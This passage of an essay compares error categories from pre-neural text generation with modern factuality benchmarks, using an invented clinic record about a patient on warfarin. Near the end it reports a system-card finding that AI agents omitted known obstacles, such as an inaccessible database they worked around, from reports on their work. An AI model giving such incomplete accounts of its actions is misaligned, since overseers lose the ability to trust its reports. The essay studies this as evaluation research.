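# What error categories from pre-neural text generation offer for evaluating modern language models

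## How text generators worked before neural networks, and what counted as an error

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer. For most of the field's history, the input was not text but data, such as weather predictions, match statistics, or sensor readings from a baby in intensive care. Researchers call this data-to-text generation. The first commercial system, FoG, went live in 1992 and wrote weather reports in English and French for the Canadian weather service. According to Gardent's *Pre-Neural NLG*, the telephone company Southwestern Bell used PlanDoc from 1996 to write up simulations its engineers had run.

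Before neural networks, developers built text generators from hand-written rules and, later, also from statistical models. Neural networks started to take over around 2015, according to Reiter's *Natural Language Generation* (2024). Since late 2022, most attention has gone to large language models such as ChatGPT.

The older programs split the job into separate tasks, and each task could go wrong in its own way. A program could pick the wrong facts, join true facts so that readers drew a false conclusion, or use a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. It is still unclear how much of the experience with these errors applies to models that produce the whole text in one go.

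### An invented record and six tasks

Take a small clinic record, made up for the purpose. It holds five facts:

- F1: Mrs Lee takes warfarin.
- F2: She fell on Monday.
- F3: Tuesday's head scan was normal.
- F4: On Wednesday she started an antibiotic for a chest infection.
- F5: Her sister, who lives with her, takes insulin.

A program has to turn this into a short note for a doctor who will see Mrs Lee on Thursday. F1 is important because warfarin slows clotting, which makes a bleed after a fall more dangerous, and because some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect. A decent note would be: "Mrs Lee, who takes warfarin, fell on Monday. A head scan on Tuesday was normal. On Wednesday she started an antibiotic for a chest infection."

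The standard account of how to get from the record to the note comes from two computational linguists, Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale. They described six basic tasks in *Building applied natural language generation systems* (1997), and their 2000 textbook became the usual reference for those tasks.

Content selection, also called content determination, means choosing which facts to include. The data nearly always contain more than anyone wants to read. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) gives the example of a football report, which does not need every pass and foul. The right choice depends on the reader and the purpose. The note for Thursday's doctor should include F1 to F4 and can leave out F5, but a nurse who visits the household might well want F5.

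Document structuring puts the chosen facts in order and groups them. Mrs Lee's facts are in date order, with the warfarin first because it is relevant to everything after it. Developers often used a schema, a fixed script for one kind of text. A simple schema in Gardent's lecture gives the month's temperature, its rainfall, the number of rainy days and the year's rainfall so far, always in that order.

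The program must then choose words, a task called lexicalisation, which was harder than it sounds. In SumTime, a project on weather forecasts that Reiter worked on, researchers counted what five forecasters meant by "by evening". One used it 30 times for six o'clock and twice for midnight, while another used it twice for six o'clock and 80 times for midnight. The phrase is grammatical, and it matches the data in the sense its writer intended. The team therefore made their program avoid any phrase whose meaning depended on the author.

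Aggregation combines several facts into one sentence or phrase. Gatt and Krahmer start from three sentences, each giving the minute and second of a goal by Sadio Mane for Southampton. Merging them into the statement that he scored three times in under three minutes produces a new, more general fact. In other cases the program only removes repeated words, shortening "he scored in the 12th minute and he scored again in the 13th" to "he scored in the 12th minute and again in the 13th". Linguists call this ellipsis, leaving out words that the reader can supply.

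The next task is choosing referring expressions, the names, descriptions and pronouns that identify particular things. "Mrs Lee", "the patient" and "she" can all refer to the same woman. Gatt and Krahmer explain that this task differs from ordinary word choice because the expression has to distinguish one thing from others it could be confused with. For example, "Miriam" is enough to identify a student only if no one else in the class has that name.

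The last step, grammatical realisation, handles word order, verb endings, agreement and punctuation. The simplest method is a template with gaps for the player, the team and the minute. More ambitious projects used a general-purpose grammar program. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) point out in *Natural Language Generation* that different projects could share one, since English grammar is the same in a forecast and a medical note. Content selection, however, needed new rules for each subject about what mattered.

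### A pipeline that runs one way

Developers usually grouped the six tasks into three modules. A document planner selected and ordered the facts, a microplanner handled word choice, aggregation and reference, and a realiser produced the sentences. Each module passed its output to the next, with no feedback to earlier modules.

In 1994 Reiter's *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* compared five application-oriented systems with very different theoretical backgrounds. All five used a one-way pipeline, even though many papers had argued against pipelines and hardly any had argued for them. The reason was engineering. A one-way pipeline of N modules has N − 1 interfaces to build and debug, compared with 2(N − 1) if neighbouring modules pass data in both directions and N(N − 1) if every module connects to every other. With five modules,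 these come to 4, 8 and 20 interfaces.

The saving had a drawback, and the people who accepted it knew what it was. Reiter takes an example from two critics of pipelines, Laurence Danlos and Fiammetta Namer. The French pronouns *le* and *la* both shorten to *l'* before a vowel. A program that chooses its pronoun early can settle on *la*, which is clear because it could refer to only one feminine noun. If a later step then puts a word beginning with a vowel after it, the pronoun becomes *l'* and could mean either of two things. Reiter replied that context would make the meaning clear in the great majority of cases, and that where a misreading would matter, the program should perhaps not use a pronoun at all. That seems a reasonable engineering judgement. His discussion also describes an error, its cause and its likely consequences, well before anyone had drawn up a list of error types.

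The same problem was known elsewhere as the "generation gap", in which an early choice has consequences that appear only once the sentence has been generated. Gatt and Krahmer mention a program that fixed the order of its sentences, but the result turned out to be ambiguous after the realiser had added words and punctuation. Some developers added a revision step to catch such cases, which made their systems slower.

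Mellish, Scott and colleagues (2006), in *A Reference Architecture for Natural Language Generation Systems*, compared 19 applied systems with the standard three-module design. Nearly all of them fitted its broad outline, with one main exception, but they differed in the details. Most tasks could appear in any of the three modules, or across two, and word choice quite often happened in two separate phases. Most systems divided the text into sentences and paragraphs in the document planner, whereas Reiter and Dale had assigned that job to the microplanner. The systems thus shared a set of tasks but did not agree on which module should perform each one. This is useful for naming errors by task, since "an aggregation error" can mean that facts were badly combined without implying which module combined them.

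### What statistics replaced

In the late 1990s, researchers began replacing hand-written rules with patterns learned from collections of text. They did this one task at a time, and Gatt and Krahmer's survey shows that the results were uneven.

Realisation was among the easier targets for statistical methods, because collections of parsed sentences already existed. Irene Langkilde and Kevin Knight used a small hand-written grammar to produce many candidate sentences, then used counts of short word sequences to pick the most likely one. Such counts rank "the black cat" above "the cat black". The grammar still determined which sentences the program could produce. Later systems learned the grammar as well.

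Programs also began to learn content selection from data. Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata trained a program on American football records paired with match reports. It scored each event on how much it deserved a mention, and each pair of events on how strongly mentioning one was a reason to mention the other, since a report that mentions one quarterback's score may need to mention the other's. A year later, they trained a program to do aggregation in a similar way, using examples of which database entries writers had put in one sentence.

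Generators that learned from data mostly kept the same list of tasks. In 2010 Gabor Angeli, Percy Liang and Dan Klein built one that still selected content first, planned sentences second and realised them third. Other researchers treated generation as a sequence of classifiers, each working on the output of the one before, and ran into the same problem as earlier pipelines. Sina Zarrieß and Jonas Kuhn found that choosing referring expressions and building syntax each went worse when it came second. They got their best results by revising the syntax afterwards, an approach some rule-writers had arrived at decades earlier.

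Some text generators had begun to merge the stages of generation before neural networks arrived, so "pre-neural" doesn't always mean "staged". Ioannis Konstas and Mirella Lapata, for example, used one probabilistic grammar for every step from choosing database records to choosing words. Neural systems then made it normal to use a single model. Van Miltenburg and Lin describe end-to-end generation as a direct mapping from data to text in which one model handles all the steps implicitly. This leaves open whether error categories named after those steps still suit this kind of generation.

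### Three faulty notes about Mrs Lee

Content selection can fail by leaving out the fact that matters most:

> Mrs Lee fell on Monday. A head scan on Tuesday was normal. On Wednesday she started an antibiotic for a chest infection.

Every sentence agrees with the record, but the doctor doesn't learn about the warfarin. This error is an omission, which means the text lacks information it should have contained. F5 is also absent, but that isn't an error, at least for this reader. You can't tell these two absences apart from the text alone. You also need the record and some idea of what the doctor has to decide.

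A second note has the warfarin and gets the joining wrong:

> Mrs Lee, who takes warfarin, fell and was started on an antibiotic. A head scan was normal.

She did fall, and she did start an antibiotic. But a reader will probably conclude that she needed the antibiotic because of the fall, perhaps for an infected cut, when the record gives a chest infection as the reason. Philosophers of language call this an implicature, something a reader reasonably infers from a sentence that does not state it. Reiter (2022) considered literally true but misleading texts unacceptable, and suspected that they would be harder to prevent than wrong numbers.

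This error could also be classed as another omission, since "for a chest infection" is missing and restoring those words removes the false conclusion. But keeping the two events in separate sentences with their dates removes it too. Each repair suggests a different name for the fault, and we can't tell from the text alone which is right.

The last note concerns the household:

> Mrs Lee lives with her sister. She takes insulin.

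The program used "she" to refer to the sister, but many readers will take it to mean Mrs Lee, the subject of the previous sentence, and believe that Mrs Lee has diabetes. Whether the second sentence is true depends on who "she" is, and readers can't tell from the text. The French *l'* caused the same problem, but here the ambiguity involves a drug.

### What counts as a text error

The most useful definition of an error came after neural systems came to dominate the field's conferences. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) defines text errors as "countable instances of things that went wrong", identified from the generated text. The text can be wrong with respect to the data, an outside source of knowledge, or the purpose of the communication.

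Some errors can be identified only by considering the text's purpose. The note without warfarin is an error because it omits something the doctor needs, even though it contradicts neither the record nor the world. Purpose also makes some errors relative. Formal prose, for example, is an error only if the system is supposed to write informally. Requiring errors to be countable excludes problems like bias or monotony, which belong to a whole body of output and can't be marked in a single text.

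Van Miltenburg and colleagues then distinguish the product (the text) from the process that made it. An error in the text may come from a system problem, where part of the program malfunctions, or a data problem, where the input was wrong. If a player scores three goals but the database lists only one, even a program that works perfectly will write a false report.

The warfarin may be missing from Mrs Lee's note because someone wrote a rule that ranks long-standing medicines as unimportant, or because the pharmacy's list never reached the clinic's database. The two notes would be identical, so reading them would not show which fault had occurred. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore advise care with terms like "omission" and "hallucination", which they regard as descriptions of the process. Their caution about "hallucination" is easy to accept, because people use the word almost exclusively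 for neural systems, and a category that applies to only one kind of program is no use for comparing different kinds. "Omission" seems harmless as long as it means only that the information is absent and implies nothing about how it was lost. The same goes for labels borrowed from the six tasks.

It can be hard to tell whether an error comes from the program or the data. Babytalk, a family of systems that Reiter and colleagues built to summarise intensive-care records of newborn babies, received heart rates of zero whenever a sensor lost contact with the skin. Nurses also entered the times of procedures from memory, sometimes long afterwards, so a baby's blood oxygen could seem to rise before anyone had turned up the supply. Babytalk had components to filter out the false zeros and correct the times. If one of these components missed an error, the data were wrong, but the program should have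 caught it. The mistake in the text is the same either way, and whether it counts as a data problem or a program problem depends on what the developers had promised.

Rule-based systems generally produced stiffer but more reliable text than neural systems do, but they were not always accurate. Van Deemter and Reiter observe in *“Lying” in computer-generated texts* that explicitly programmed systems have bugs like any other software, and that bugs put false statements into texts. They also think omissions are inevitable in every kind of system, because a text short enough to read cannot include everything that might be relevant.

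### No agreed list of errors

The field had a clear list of tasks but no agreed list of errors. Van Miltenburg and colleagues planned to build a general taxonomy from the errors reported in papers at the field's own conferences, but they gave up because the papers reported too few.

They reviewed papers from three conferences, held five years apart, and kept those whose main contribution included a system that produces text. They then counted how many mentioned errors in the output and how many included a proper error analysis, in which annotators find the errors and sort them into categories.

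| Conference year | Suitable papers | Mention output errors | Contain an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 |

The number of error analyses rose from none in 2010 to one in 2015 and four in 2020. These totals overstate how much error analysis covers pre-neural generation, since neural systems dominated the field by 2020. The only analysis in the 36 papers from 2010 and 2015 sorted the output of a Spanish generator by existing lists of grammatical and drafting errors. It did not use categories such as a missing fact or an unclear pronoun. Two of the four analyses from 2020 did trace errors back to steps in the system. One of them, on summaries of court dockets, examined whether the program lost a missing paragraph when it extracted information or when it wrote the text.

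Three conferences are a small sample, and the count leaves out studies that examine other people's systems without presenting a new one. The annotators excluded an important 2020 study of that type under their own rule, though including it would hardly change the result. A count of published analyses is also a poor measure of what developers knew. Someone who spends a year debugging a generator learns a lot about how it fails, and most of that never gets into a conference paper.

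More recent schemes haven't produced agreement either. In *Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) took several false sentences about a temperature and worked out how published classifications would label them. One would label them all "incorrect number", while others would put them in different categories. There is also no accepted way to weigh one error against another. Van Deemter and Reiter would like a score card that gives key facts more weight than side issues, and misleading errors more weight than typos that readers can correct, but they say nobody can make one yet.

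So the categories have to be put together from other evidence. One source is the design of algorithms. The designer of a procedure for choosing referring expressions must define success, which means that the description fits the intended thing and none of the others it might be confused with. A text that breaks this condition contains an error by the designer's own standard. Another source is evaluations of finished systems, in which doctors, nurses and other readers complained about particular sentences. A third is records of edits, such as the changes that forecasters made to SumTime's drafts before sending them out. Each source is biased, because designers write about the errors their algorithms can prevent, readers complain about what they notice, and forecasters may change a correct phrase simply because they would have worded it differently.

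## What current factuality benchmarks measure

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring how often a model gets facts right. Its designers must define what counts as an error, and the two usual labels are omission and hallucination. A hallucination is content in the output that is false or that the source does not support.

Neither label can be used as it stands. Suppose a note adds that Mrs Lee, the patient in the invented clinic record, is allergic to penicillin. The statement is true, but the record doesn't support it because it has nothing about allergies. Some benchmarks check statements against a supplied source and others check them against the world, so the same sentence can pass one and fail another. Whether an omission counts as an error depends on what the reader needs, as the example of the missing warfarin showed.

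### Four ways to get a restaurant wrong

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (Van Deemter, 2024) uses classical logic to classify the ways a text can fail to match its data. In its example, a program has to put all three facts in a record into words: x is a restaurant, its food is Italian, and its prices are low.

He asks whether the output follows from the input, which means that the output must be true whenever the input is. He also asks whether the input follows from the output. If both answers are yes, text and data match. Otherwise there are four possibilities:

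- The output is too weak. "x is an Italian restaurant" follows from the record, but it has lost the price.
- The output is too strong. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" contains everything in the record and adds that the food is vegetarian.
- The output is independent of the input. "x is a veggie restaurant" doesn't follow from the record, the record doesn't follow from it, and both could be true.
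- The output contradicts the input. "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" can't be true if the record is.

The last case works only if a restaurant has a single cuisine, so even a toy example needs some background knowledge. The same scheme applies to numbers. If the data put the temperature between 20° and 30°, then "between 25° and 35°" is independent of the data, because 27° fits both ranges and 22° fits only the data's range.

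An output can also be a tautology or a contradiction. "x is Italian or not" is true of everything, so it is the weakest possible output. "x is a veggie steak restaurant" contradicts itself. Self-contradictions are worth looking for because a checker can find them without any source. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives the example of a medical summary that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer", one of which must be false even if nobody knows which.

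Earlier schemes sort the restaurant sentences differently. Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner (2020) asked the same two logical questions but used only two labels. They labelled it a hallucination if the output doesn't follow from the input, and an omission if the input doesn't follow from the output. Ziwei Ji and colleagues (2023) divided hallucinations into intrinsic, which contradict the source, and extrinsic, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter (2020) sorted errors mainly by the kind of expression that was wrong, such as a number, a name or some other word.

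| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter | Van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | omission | no label | no label | too weak |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic hallucination | wrong word | too strong |
| "a veggie restaurant" | both | extrinsic hallucination | wrong word | independent |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | both | intrinsic hallucination | no label | contradiction |

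These are van Deemter's own readings of the schemes, and he admits that other readings are possible in some cases. For instance, "Norwegian" might count as a wrong name under Thomson and Reiter's scheme.

Each older scheme groups together errors that carry different risks. Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the third and fourth sentences the same pair of labels. It would also give the same labels to a clinical note that replaces the scan result with an unrecorded allergy and to one that calls a normal scan abnormal. The first row matters more for omissions, because two of the three schemes have no label for a text whose only fault is that something is missing.

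The logical categories could be scored automatically if a program could decide whether one text follows from another, a task known as natural language inference. But what follows from a text is less clear outside the toy example. For instance, it is debatable whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°. A comment under Reiter's post gives a better example. If a record lists type 1 diabetes, a summary that calls the patient insulin-dependent is supported by the record. If the record lists type 2, the same words are a hallucination unless the record mentions insulin elsewhere. A checker that compares only words will get one of these wrong.

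### Texts that don't have to contain everything

Van Deemter says his analysis applies in full only when the text has to express all the information in its input. Dušek and Kasner could treat every missing fact as an omission because the systems they studied received preselected facts.

The good note for Thursday's doctor leaves out the sister's insulin, which is in Mrs Lee's record, so by the logical test it is too weak. The faulty note, which leaves out the warfarin, is also too weak. The test therefore puts a sensible omission and a dangerous one in the same category. To separate them, you would have to compare the notes with only the part of the record that this doctor needs, and no rule of logic determines which part that is.

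For language models, the effect of the restriction depends on the task. A translation should express everything in the original, so both logical questions still make sense. A summary should follow from its source but shouldn't entail everything in it. An essay or an answer to a general question has no clear input, so van Deemter would ask whether the output is true and informative enough for its purpose. He considers it optimistic to think that these questions always have objective answers. He also thinks that how we should classify errors depends heavily on the task and not at all on the type of program. If he is right, an error category doesn't become obsolete just because the program that inspired it had separate stages.

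Leaving information out can be the right choice. Van Deemter and Reiter mention marketing copy, which everyone expects to omit a product's faults. They also mention a program that writes a summary about a very sick baby for the baby's grandmother. If she has a heart condition, the program probably should not tell her that the baby may die.

To deal with what readers infer, van Deemter uses a logic of beliefs and intentions, with two definitions borrowed from Chiaki Sakama, Martin Caminada and Andreas Herzig (2010). A speaker withholds information when they don't communicate something true and the hearer believes they would have communicated it if it were true. For example, if a forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, people reasonably conclude that there won't be one. A half-truth is a true statement from which the hearer draws a false conclusion that the speaker never stated, as when a man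 boasts of his permanent job at a company without adding that it is nearly bankrupt.

These definitions fit Mrs Lee's notes fairly well. A doctor reading about a fall will expect the note to mention any blood thinner, so the missing warfarin counts as withheld, while the sister's insulin doesn't because nobody expects to hear about it. The two logical questions couldn't distinguish these omissions. The test is still incomplete, since a doctor who never thought about blood thinners wouldn't expect the note to mention one but would still need to know. Under the same definitions, the note that joins the fall to the antibiotic is a half-truth.

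Van Deemter's versions of the two definitions do not require an intention to deceive, which makes them convenient for judging software. In 2024 he thought no existing inference program could detect the cases they describe, and he expected human annotators to disagree substantially. Programs have improved a lot since then, but disagreement among annotators would leave no settled answer to score even a perfect program against.

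Reiter more simply counts any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue as a hallucination, whether or not it is literally true. This definition rightly treats misleading statements as harmful, but it makes the count depend on the reader. Some basketball fans take a team's "frontcourt" to be three players and others take it to be two, so they disagreed about whether one sentence in a match report was an error. Using one label for false and misleading sentences is also a problem because a check against the data can find a false sentence but may well miss a misleading one.

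### Short questions with one answer

Asking for one fact is the simplest way to avoid arguments about what a text should contain. OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024 with 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single answer that would not change over time. The writers looked for questions that OpenAI's models sometimes got wrong, and a second person had to reach the same answer to each question independently.

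The model gets the question and normally has to answer from what it learned in training, without searching. Another model compares its reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If C is the number of correct answers, A the number of attempts and N the number of questions, the benchmark combines C/N and C/A in a harmonic mean:

F = 2C / (A + N)

If a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, its F is 60%. If it had declined to answer 20 of the questions it got wrong, the number correct (C) would still be 60, but the number attempted (A) would fall to 80, and F would rise to about 67%. The score therefore somewhat rewards declining to answer over answering incorrectly.

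In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the original SimpleQA had wrong reference answers, too many questions on some topics, and questions that largely repeated each other. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and improved the grading prompt, which left 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, got an F-score of 55.6% on the new set. Google also gives its plain accuracy as 54.5%. If both figures come from the same run, the F-score formula implies that the model attempted about 96% of the questions.

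Whoever writes a short factual question has already selected the content of the answer. A model with access to Mrs Lee's record will very likely answer "warfarin" when asked which of her medicines slows clotting, but it might still leave warfarin out of a note if nobody told it to mention the drug. Short questions measure whether a model can produce a fact on request, so they miss this kind of omission. A one-word answer also has no facts to combine and seldom includes a pronoun that a reader could misread.

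### Answers checked against a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, is closer to the older data-to-text task because the model is given a source. Each prompt consists of a document, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents cover fields such as medicine, law and finance, and the longest run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Judge models then grade the response in two steps. They first decide whether it adequately addresses the request, and disqualify it if it doesn't, however accurate it is. Without this step, a model could do well by giving very short or evasive answers. The judges then decide whether the document supports every statement that needs support, and a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. The original version averaged the scores of three judges, each from a different company, because models tend to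 favour the output of their own family.

In van Deemter's terms, the second step checks whether the output follows from the input. The first step is a loose substitute for checking whether the output contains enough. It would reject a reply that ignored half the request. It is less certain to reject the note without warfarin, because that note covers a fall, a scan and a new medicine in good order and so looks like an adequate answer to a request for a short clinical note. To see the problem, the judge would have to go back to the record and look for what else the doctor needs. A careful judge might do that, but an instruction to look for unsupported statements doesn't require it.

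The judges read the whole response rather than a list of separate facts, so they could in principle notice a misleading combination of facts or an unclear pronoun. How often they do depends on how their instructions define "supported".

Google DeepMind (2025) expanded this benchmark into a suite with four parts. It kept Grounding and added Parametric, which tests knowledge from training, Search, which lets the model use a search tool, and Multimodal, which asks about images. The Multimodal part tests completeness directly. People listed the facts a good answer should include and marked the essential ones, and a response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the reference. Multimodal scores were generally the lowest of the four. This could be because of the completeness requirement or because the images are harder, and the overall scores can't separate the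 two.

### Long answers split into claims

A biography or an explanation may contain fifty facts, some right and some wrong, so a single verdict on the whole text throws away most of the information. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. (The idea of scoring small units of content is older and comes from work on summaries.) They asked models for biographies, had a language model split each one into claims, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. With S for the number of supported claims and N for the number of unsupported ones, a text's score is

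claim precision = S / (S + N)

A model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers. ChatGPT, as it was in early 2023, scored about 58%.

The method gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong criminal conviction. It also measures only precision, as its designers knew, so a model that writes three safe sentences about each person can score higher than one that writes three informative paragraphs with a few mistakes. The number of claims is also somewhat arbitrary, since the same sentence may yield two claims or four. Reiter notes that the number of hallucinations in a text can depend on how someone analyses it.

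A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford tried to deal with the short-answer problem. They wrote LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and a checking procedure called SAFE. A language model carries out its steps:

1. It splits the response into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, replacing pronouns and vague descriptions with names.
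3. It discards facts that are not relevant to the prompt.
4. It searches Google for each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

The relevance step deals with a gap that van Deemter found in his own analysis. Logical relations don't capture what a sentence is about, so "The cat is on the mat" and "x is a veggie restaurant" both count as independent of the restaurant record.

To reward longer answers, Wei and colleagues combined precision with a second term. S and N now count only relevant facts, and K is the number of facts a reader is supposed to want:

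recall at K = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K), or 0 if S is 0

"Long-form factuality in large language models" uses two values of K: 64, roughly the number of facts in a typical response, and 178, the most in any response. A response with 40 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.8, a recall at 64 of 40/64, or 0.625, and an F1@64 of about 0.70. A longer response with 64 supported facts and 16 unsupported ones has the same precision, but its recall at 64 is 1 and its F1@64 is about 0.89.

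"Recall" is a loose name for this measure. Recall normally means the share of the right items that were found, which requires a list of the right items. No such list exists for a prompt like "Tell me about the Eiffel Tower", and writing one for each of 2,280 prompts would be expensive and open to dispute. So K is a target number of facts, and any relevant supported fact counts towards it. The recall term therefore measures how much true material a response contains, regardless of its importance.

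### Mrs Lee's notes under claim precision

Claim precision is easy to try on the three faulty texts: the note without the warfarin, the note that joins the fall to the antibiotic, and the household text with the unclear "she". Splitting them roughly along the lines of the record gives these results:

| Faulty text | Claims | Supported | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warfarin | She fell on Monday; Tuesday's scan was normal; she started an antibiotic on Wednesday for a chest infection | 3 of 3 | 100% |
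| Fall joined to antibiotic | She takes warfarin; she fell; she started an antibiotic; a scan was normal | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Unclear "she", read as the sister | Mrs Lee lives with her sister; the sister takes insulin | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Unclear "she", read as Mrs Lee | Mrs Lee lives with her sister; Mrs Lee takes insulin | 1 of 2 | 50% |

Finer splitting would change the number of claims but not the perfect scores.

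Better fact-checking cannot catch the missing warfarin, because every claim in the text is true and the error is an omission. F1@K does penalize the omission, but only because the note has fewer supported facts. With K set to 4, the number of facts in the good note, the good note scores 1 and the note without warfarin scores about 0.86. Adding the sister's insulin to the faulty note gives it four supported facts and returns its score to 1, although the warfarin is still missing. SAFE's relevance step might remove the insulin, which would lower the score to about 0.86 again. It would be less likely to remove the name of the doctor who read the scan, if the record had one, and adding that name would also return the score to 1.

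In the example of the fall and the antibiotic, splitting the text hides the error, because the false suggestion comes from putting the two events in one clause and the procedure starts by separating them. Before splitting the text, a checker could ask a model what a reader would conclude from each sentence and add those conclusions to the list of claims. "The antibiotic was for an injury from the fall" would then be on the list and fail against the record. Van Deemter recommends a similar approach, in which evaluators take implicatures into account before they judge a sentence. The risk is that the model invents conclusions no real reader would draw, and the checker then counts them as the writer's errors.

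Existing steps have a fair chance of catching only one of the three errors, the ambiguous pronoun. SAFE rewrites "She takes insulin" before checking it. If the rewriting model replaces "She" with "Mrs Lee", as many readers would understand it, the claim fails and precision drops to 50%. But the result depends on the model's input. With only the text, the model has the same information as the reader. If it is also given the record, it may use the writer's intended meaning, "the sister", and the claim then passes without the evaluation recording the ambiguity. A procedure that skips rewriting is worse still, because a loose comparison accepts the claim if any woman in the record takes insulin.

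Even good rewriting misclassifies the error when a sentence has two readings and only one is true. It picks one reading, so the ambiguity is recorded as either a false statement or no error. A better step would check every plausible reading and flag the sentence whenever the verdicts differ. That would take more model calls, which matters less now than it did when Wei and colleagues designed SAFE.

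### What system cards and leaderboards report

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards or model cards, which describe how they tested a model. The clearest factuality scores from the past year come from tests that use short questions.

Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the models it tested on its FACTS suite, at 68.8%. It made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Search part and 35% fewer on the Parametric part. According to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes results on SimpleQA Verified, 100Q-Hard (Anthropic's own set of difficult questions) and AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant subjects.

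| Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 54.5% correct |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% correct |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS suite | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SimpleQA Verified | 70.2% correct |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AA-Omniscience | 70.8% correct |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60.1% correct |

On 100Q-Hard, the model was unsure in 12.9% of cases and wrong in 27%. The two-point gap between Google's and Anthropic's models on SimpleQA Verified means little because each company ran its own test. Both companies have since released newer models, Google with Gemini 4 and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so 72% is not necessarily the limit of what current models can do. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first among 74, with an Intelligence Index of 65, but the index measures general ability,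 not factuality.

OpenAI instead tests for hallucinations using cases flagged by users. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on hallucinations has a single subsection, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The same is true of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Using these cases ties the test to errors that matter to someone, but it probably also tilts the test towards errors that people can see. For example, a doctor who doesn't know about Mrs Lee's warfarin can't flag its absence.

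The extent of this tilt is hard to judge. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

All three cards do include a test of omissions, HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and for each one doctors listed things that a reply should or should not do. Each item carries between −10 and 10 points, and a model's score is the points it earns as a share of the maximum. The items fall under five headings, and completeness covers more of them than accuracy does. For a conversation about Mrs Lee, a doctor could give ten points for mentioning the warfarin and take away five for suggesting that the fall led to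 the antibiotic. HealthBench therefore weights omissions by importance. OpenAI's cards report it under "Health", a chapter before hallucinations. The scores need some care, because OpenAI set up the test wrongly for GPT-6 Astra and corrected the figures 19 days after publication.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes highlights from the system card for OpenAI's newest models. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This result probably comes from the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If an agent couldn't access a database, worked around it, and then described every other step accurately without mentioning the obstacle, each claim in its report would pass a fact-check. Testers can catch the omission because they know about the obstacle,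 so they know the report should have included it.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, reports something similar in its chapter on biological risks. When expert teams used the model for a difficult job, Anthropic found that it cited literature with only shallow relevance to the problem and was poorly calibrated about "the relative importance of technical details" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A builder of older text generators would have classed both as content selection errors.

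## Content selection errors: leaving out, over-including and breaking continuity

A text has a content selection error when it contains the wrong facts for its reader, even if every sentence in it is true.

Mrs Lee's record is enough to show the main kinds. The doctor who sees her on Thursday needs to know about the warfarin, the fall, the scan and the antibiotic. Leaving out the warfarin is an omission. But a program can include everything the doctor needs and still choose badly:

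> Mrs Lee lives with her sister, who takes insulin. On Monday Mrs Lee fell. A head scan on Tuesday was normal, and on Wednesday she started an antibiotic for a chest infection. She takes warfarin.

The sister's insulin is an over-inclusion, a fact that takes up the reader's attention for no benefit. One extra sentence does little harm in a short note, but forty in a hospital summary could easily make a reader miss the one that matters. The warfarin comes last because the program gave it too little importance. Errors of this kind often cause omissions and over-inclusions too, since many programs rank facts by importance and drop those below a cutoff.

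A program can also break continuity, by dropping a step that the rest of the text depends on:

> Mrs Lee takes warfarin. A head scan on Tuesday was normal. On Wednesday she started an antibiotic for a chest infection.

This note also has an omission. It leaves out the fall, and without it the head scan makes no sense. A doctor reading the note can tell that something happened before Tuesday and look for it, whereas nothing in the note that omits warfarin would prompt a search.

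### Selection as a yes-or-no question

Writing new selection rules by hand for each subject was slow. Duboue and McKeown, in *Statistical Acquisition of Content Selection Rules for Natural Language Generation*, describe a way to learn the rules from examples, which they first published in 2003. They asked one question about every fact in the data: did the human writer use it? A program then learns to predict the answers, and its score comes from comparing its choices with the writer's:

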